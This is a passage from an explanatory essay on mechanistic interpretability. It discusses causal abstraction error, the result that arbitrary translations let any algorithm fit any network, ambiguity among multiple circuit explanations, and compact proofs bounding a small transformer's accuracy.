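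If a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a distance of 1, the explanation "because of a" has α = 0 at a threshold of 2.6 and α = 1 at 2.2. α is the distance in the worst case, so it is 1 at 2.2 even though seven of the eight predictions are correct.

Another version in the same paper averages the error over inputs, weighted by how likely they are, and then takes the highest average across interventions. Suppose b and c are each on half the time, independently of each other. Switching a off at a threshold of 2.2 then leads to a wrong prediction when b and c are both on, which is a quarter of the time, so α = 0.25. If b and c were both on in 90% of cases, α would be 0.9. The average is therefore informative only about inputs distributed like those used to compute it. A third version counts how often the error is large, which is useful when small errors are acceptable.

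The choice of the distance measure d also depends on what people want to know. A researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it no weight, so errors about it don't count. This fits Lewis's view that mechanics and road planners need different explanations, but it means a value of α is meaningless unless the researcher also reports d.

Without a limit on interventions, even good abstractions would fail. "Heat the room to 70°F" doesn't normally cover superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) reports an argument by Rubenstein and colleagues that the range of interventions has to be restricted for any simplification to be possible. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) keeps a simplified model of an object's energy valid by disallowing one kind of intervention. Restricting interventions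 is reasonable if researchers state the restriction, but they could also protect a bad explanation by ruling out the interventions that would expose it.

Beckers and colleagues also show that translating a network into an explanation's terms can magnify errors. Suppose an explanation exactly fits a simplified copy of a network, and the copy is always within α of the original. The explanation can still be wrong by k × α, where k is the most that the translation can magnify a difference. If a tiny numerical difference separates "Texas" from "California", k is very large, so even a close NLA reconstruction can lead to a different answer.

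### What it takes to implement an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses these ideas to define what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

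They describe a small network, built by hand, in which two neurons check the first pair, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the two inputs are equal, both neurons are 0. Otherwise, one neuron is positive. The description "these two neurons record whether the first pair matches" is therefore faithful, although it leaves out how far apart the inputs are and which is larger. This is a constructive abstraction, in which the variables in the explanation correspond to non-overlapping groups of neurons.

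Networks that learn the task from examples spread each variable over many neurons. In one such network, Geiger and other colleagues found no group of neurons that matched a step of the algorithm. They did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing the same points with a different set of axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two steps. Researchers may first translate the network's variables into new ones, without losing any information, and then group the new variables. The definition leaves open which translations to allow, and that choice can determine whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm.

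### Any algorithm can fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. By that standard, "The network checks the first pair and then the second" would be true, but so would a description of any other algorithm that gives the same answers.

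The proof assumes that all the possible inputs can be listed in order, even if the list never ends. It also assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed to be almost certain for transformers, and that for each possible output, every layer has an activation that would produce it. Finally, it assumes that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order and that the network solves the task.

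Roughly speaking, the proof works because a powerful enough translation can run the algorithm itself. An activation identifies the input that produced it, so the translation can compute the algorithm's answer for that input and pick an activation that makes the remaining layers produce that answer. The match therefore depends on the translation and is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

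Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models from the Pythia family, with sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the correct name. They replaced part of an activation with its value from another sentence and checked whether the model's output changed as the algorithm predicted.

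A complicated translation gave a near-perfect match even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Allowing only rotations and reflections of the activations made the match follow the model's real ability much more closely, and the match was near-perfect only in the fully trained model.

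One reply is to test the translation on new cases. The match was poor when the test sentences contained names that hadn't been used to fit the translation. Sutter and colleagues accept that such tests should be central, though their complicated translations did work on new sentences with familiar names.

Another reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree in this case but say they can't justify it formally, because nothing guarantees that networks store information in such a simple form. They think there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had yet found a causal variable stored in any of these other ways in a pretrained large language model. Both papers cite research by Engels and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues take to show that some features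 need several dimensions but are still linear.

The length of an explanation in words gives some protection against translations flexible enough to fit even random models. To state where a network holds a variable, the explanation has to include the translation or at least refer to it. A rotation is one table of numbers, the same for every input, but the eight-layer translation that fitted the random models is itself a neural network, and someone would have to explain it too.

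### When several explanations fit

Even with strict limits on translations, more than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check for each input whether it is true while the other is false.

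The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values matched the algorithms' steps under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't eliminate the ambiguity.

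These numbers partly reflect a weak test. A circuit passed if it was enough to produce the right answers, whether or not the full network relied on it. In the threshold example at 2.2, a alone produces a "yes", and so do b and c together without a. These two circuits have nothing in common, but they conflict only if each is presented as the sole reason. The explanation "either was enough" covers both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would also require researchers to account for the parts left out of the circuit.

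Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If two algorithms with different intermediate steps agree with the network under every intervention in the test, a sentence that attributes one of them to the network goes beyond the evidence. The researchers compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that make the same predictions. A pragmatic reader may not mind, since both explanations answer the same practical questions, but a reader who wants to know what the network really does can't tell from the test which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, argues that choosing the simplest explanation still leaves many incompatible circuits. In one of its examples, the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other and therefore equally simple.

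It is less clear how much this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but circuits with different structures carried out the same function. A sentence about that function could then be true of all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If that holds more widely, explanations will be least certain for borderline decisions, which people are most likely to question.

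### The price of a guarantee

The bound in the threshold example was easy to find because the network had only three inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tried to find a similar bound for a small transformer. They trained 151 copies to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the copies were right 99.92% of the time on average.

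A short explanation of how the network finds the largest number in a list is that its single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies whichever number gets the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the list is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the rest, so small effects that the explanation leaves out could matter.

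The researchers turned versions of this explanation into proofs that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Wherever a proof ignored part of the network, they assumed that part lowered accuracy as much as possible. This gives a true bound on the effect of what the explanation omits.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
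| Split the network into its main paths and check fewer lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rest of the explanation to avoid most checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention calculation further | 2 million | 31.6% |

The method in the second row needs far fewer checks because, if this kind of network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it is guaranteed to be right on the others too. The method takes about four million times less work than running the network on every list and loses less than five percentage points. Proofs shorter than this are much weaker.

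The trade-off between proof length and accuracy varies between networks. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats an explanation as good if it allows a better combination of length and accuracy. But the proofs concern accuracy, and don't show that the explanation behind them is the only one that fits. The networks also had only one layer and no feed-forward part.

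Much of the lost accuracy comes from assuming the worst about parts that are harmless in practice. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, the average accuracy barely changed. But small errors are hard to rule out in a proof. The attention calculation multiplies four tables of numbers, and each can be simplified with only a small error. If the proof assumes that all four errors combine in the worst possible way, the total is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

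The researchers speculate that there is often no short description of why such errors don't build up that people could understand. In that case, a brief explanation could be faithful even if no one has a brief proof that it is. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would probably be closer to the network's real accuracy but could still miss a case like the fifth row of the threshold table.
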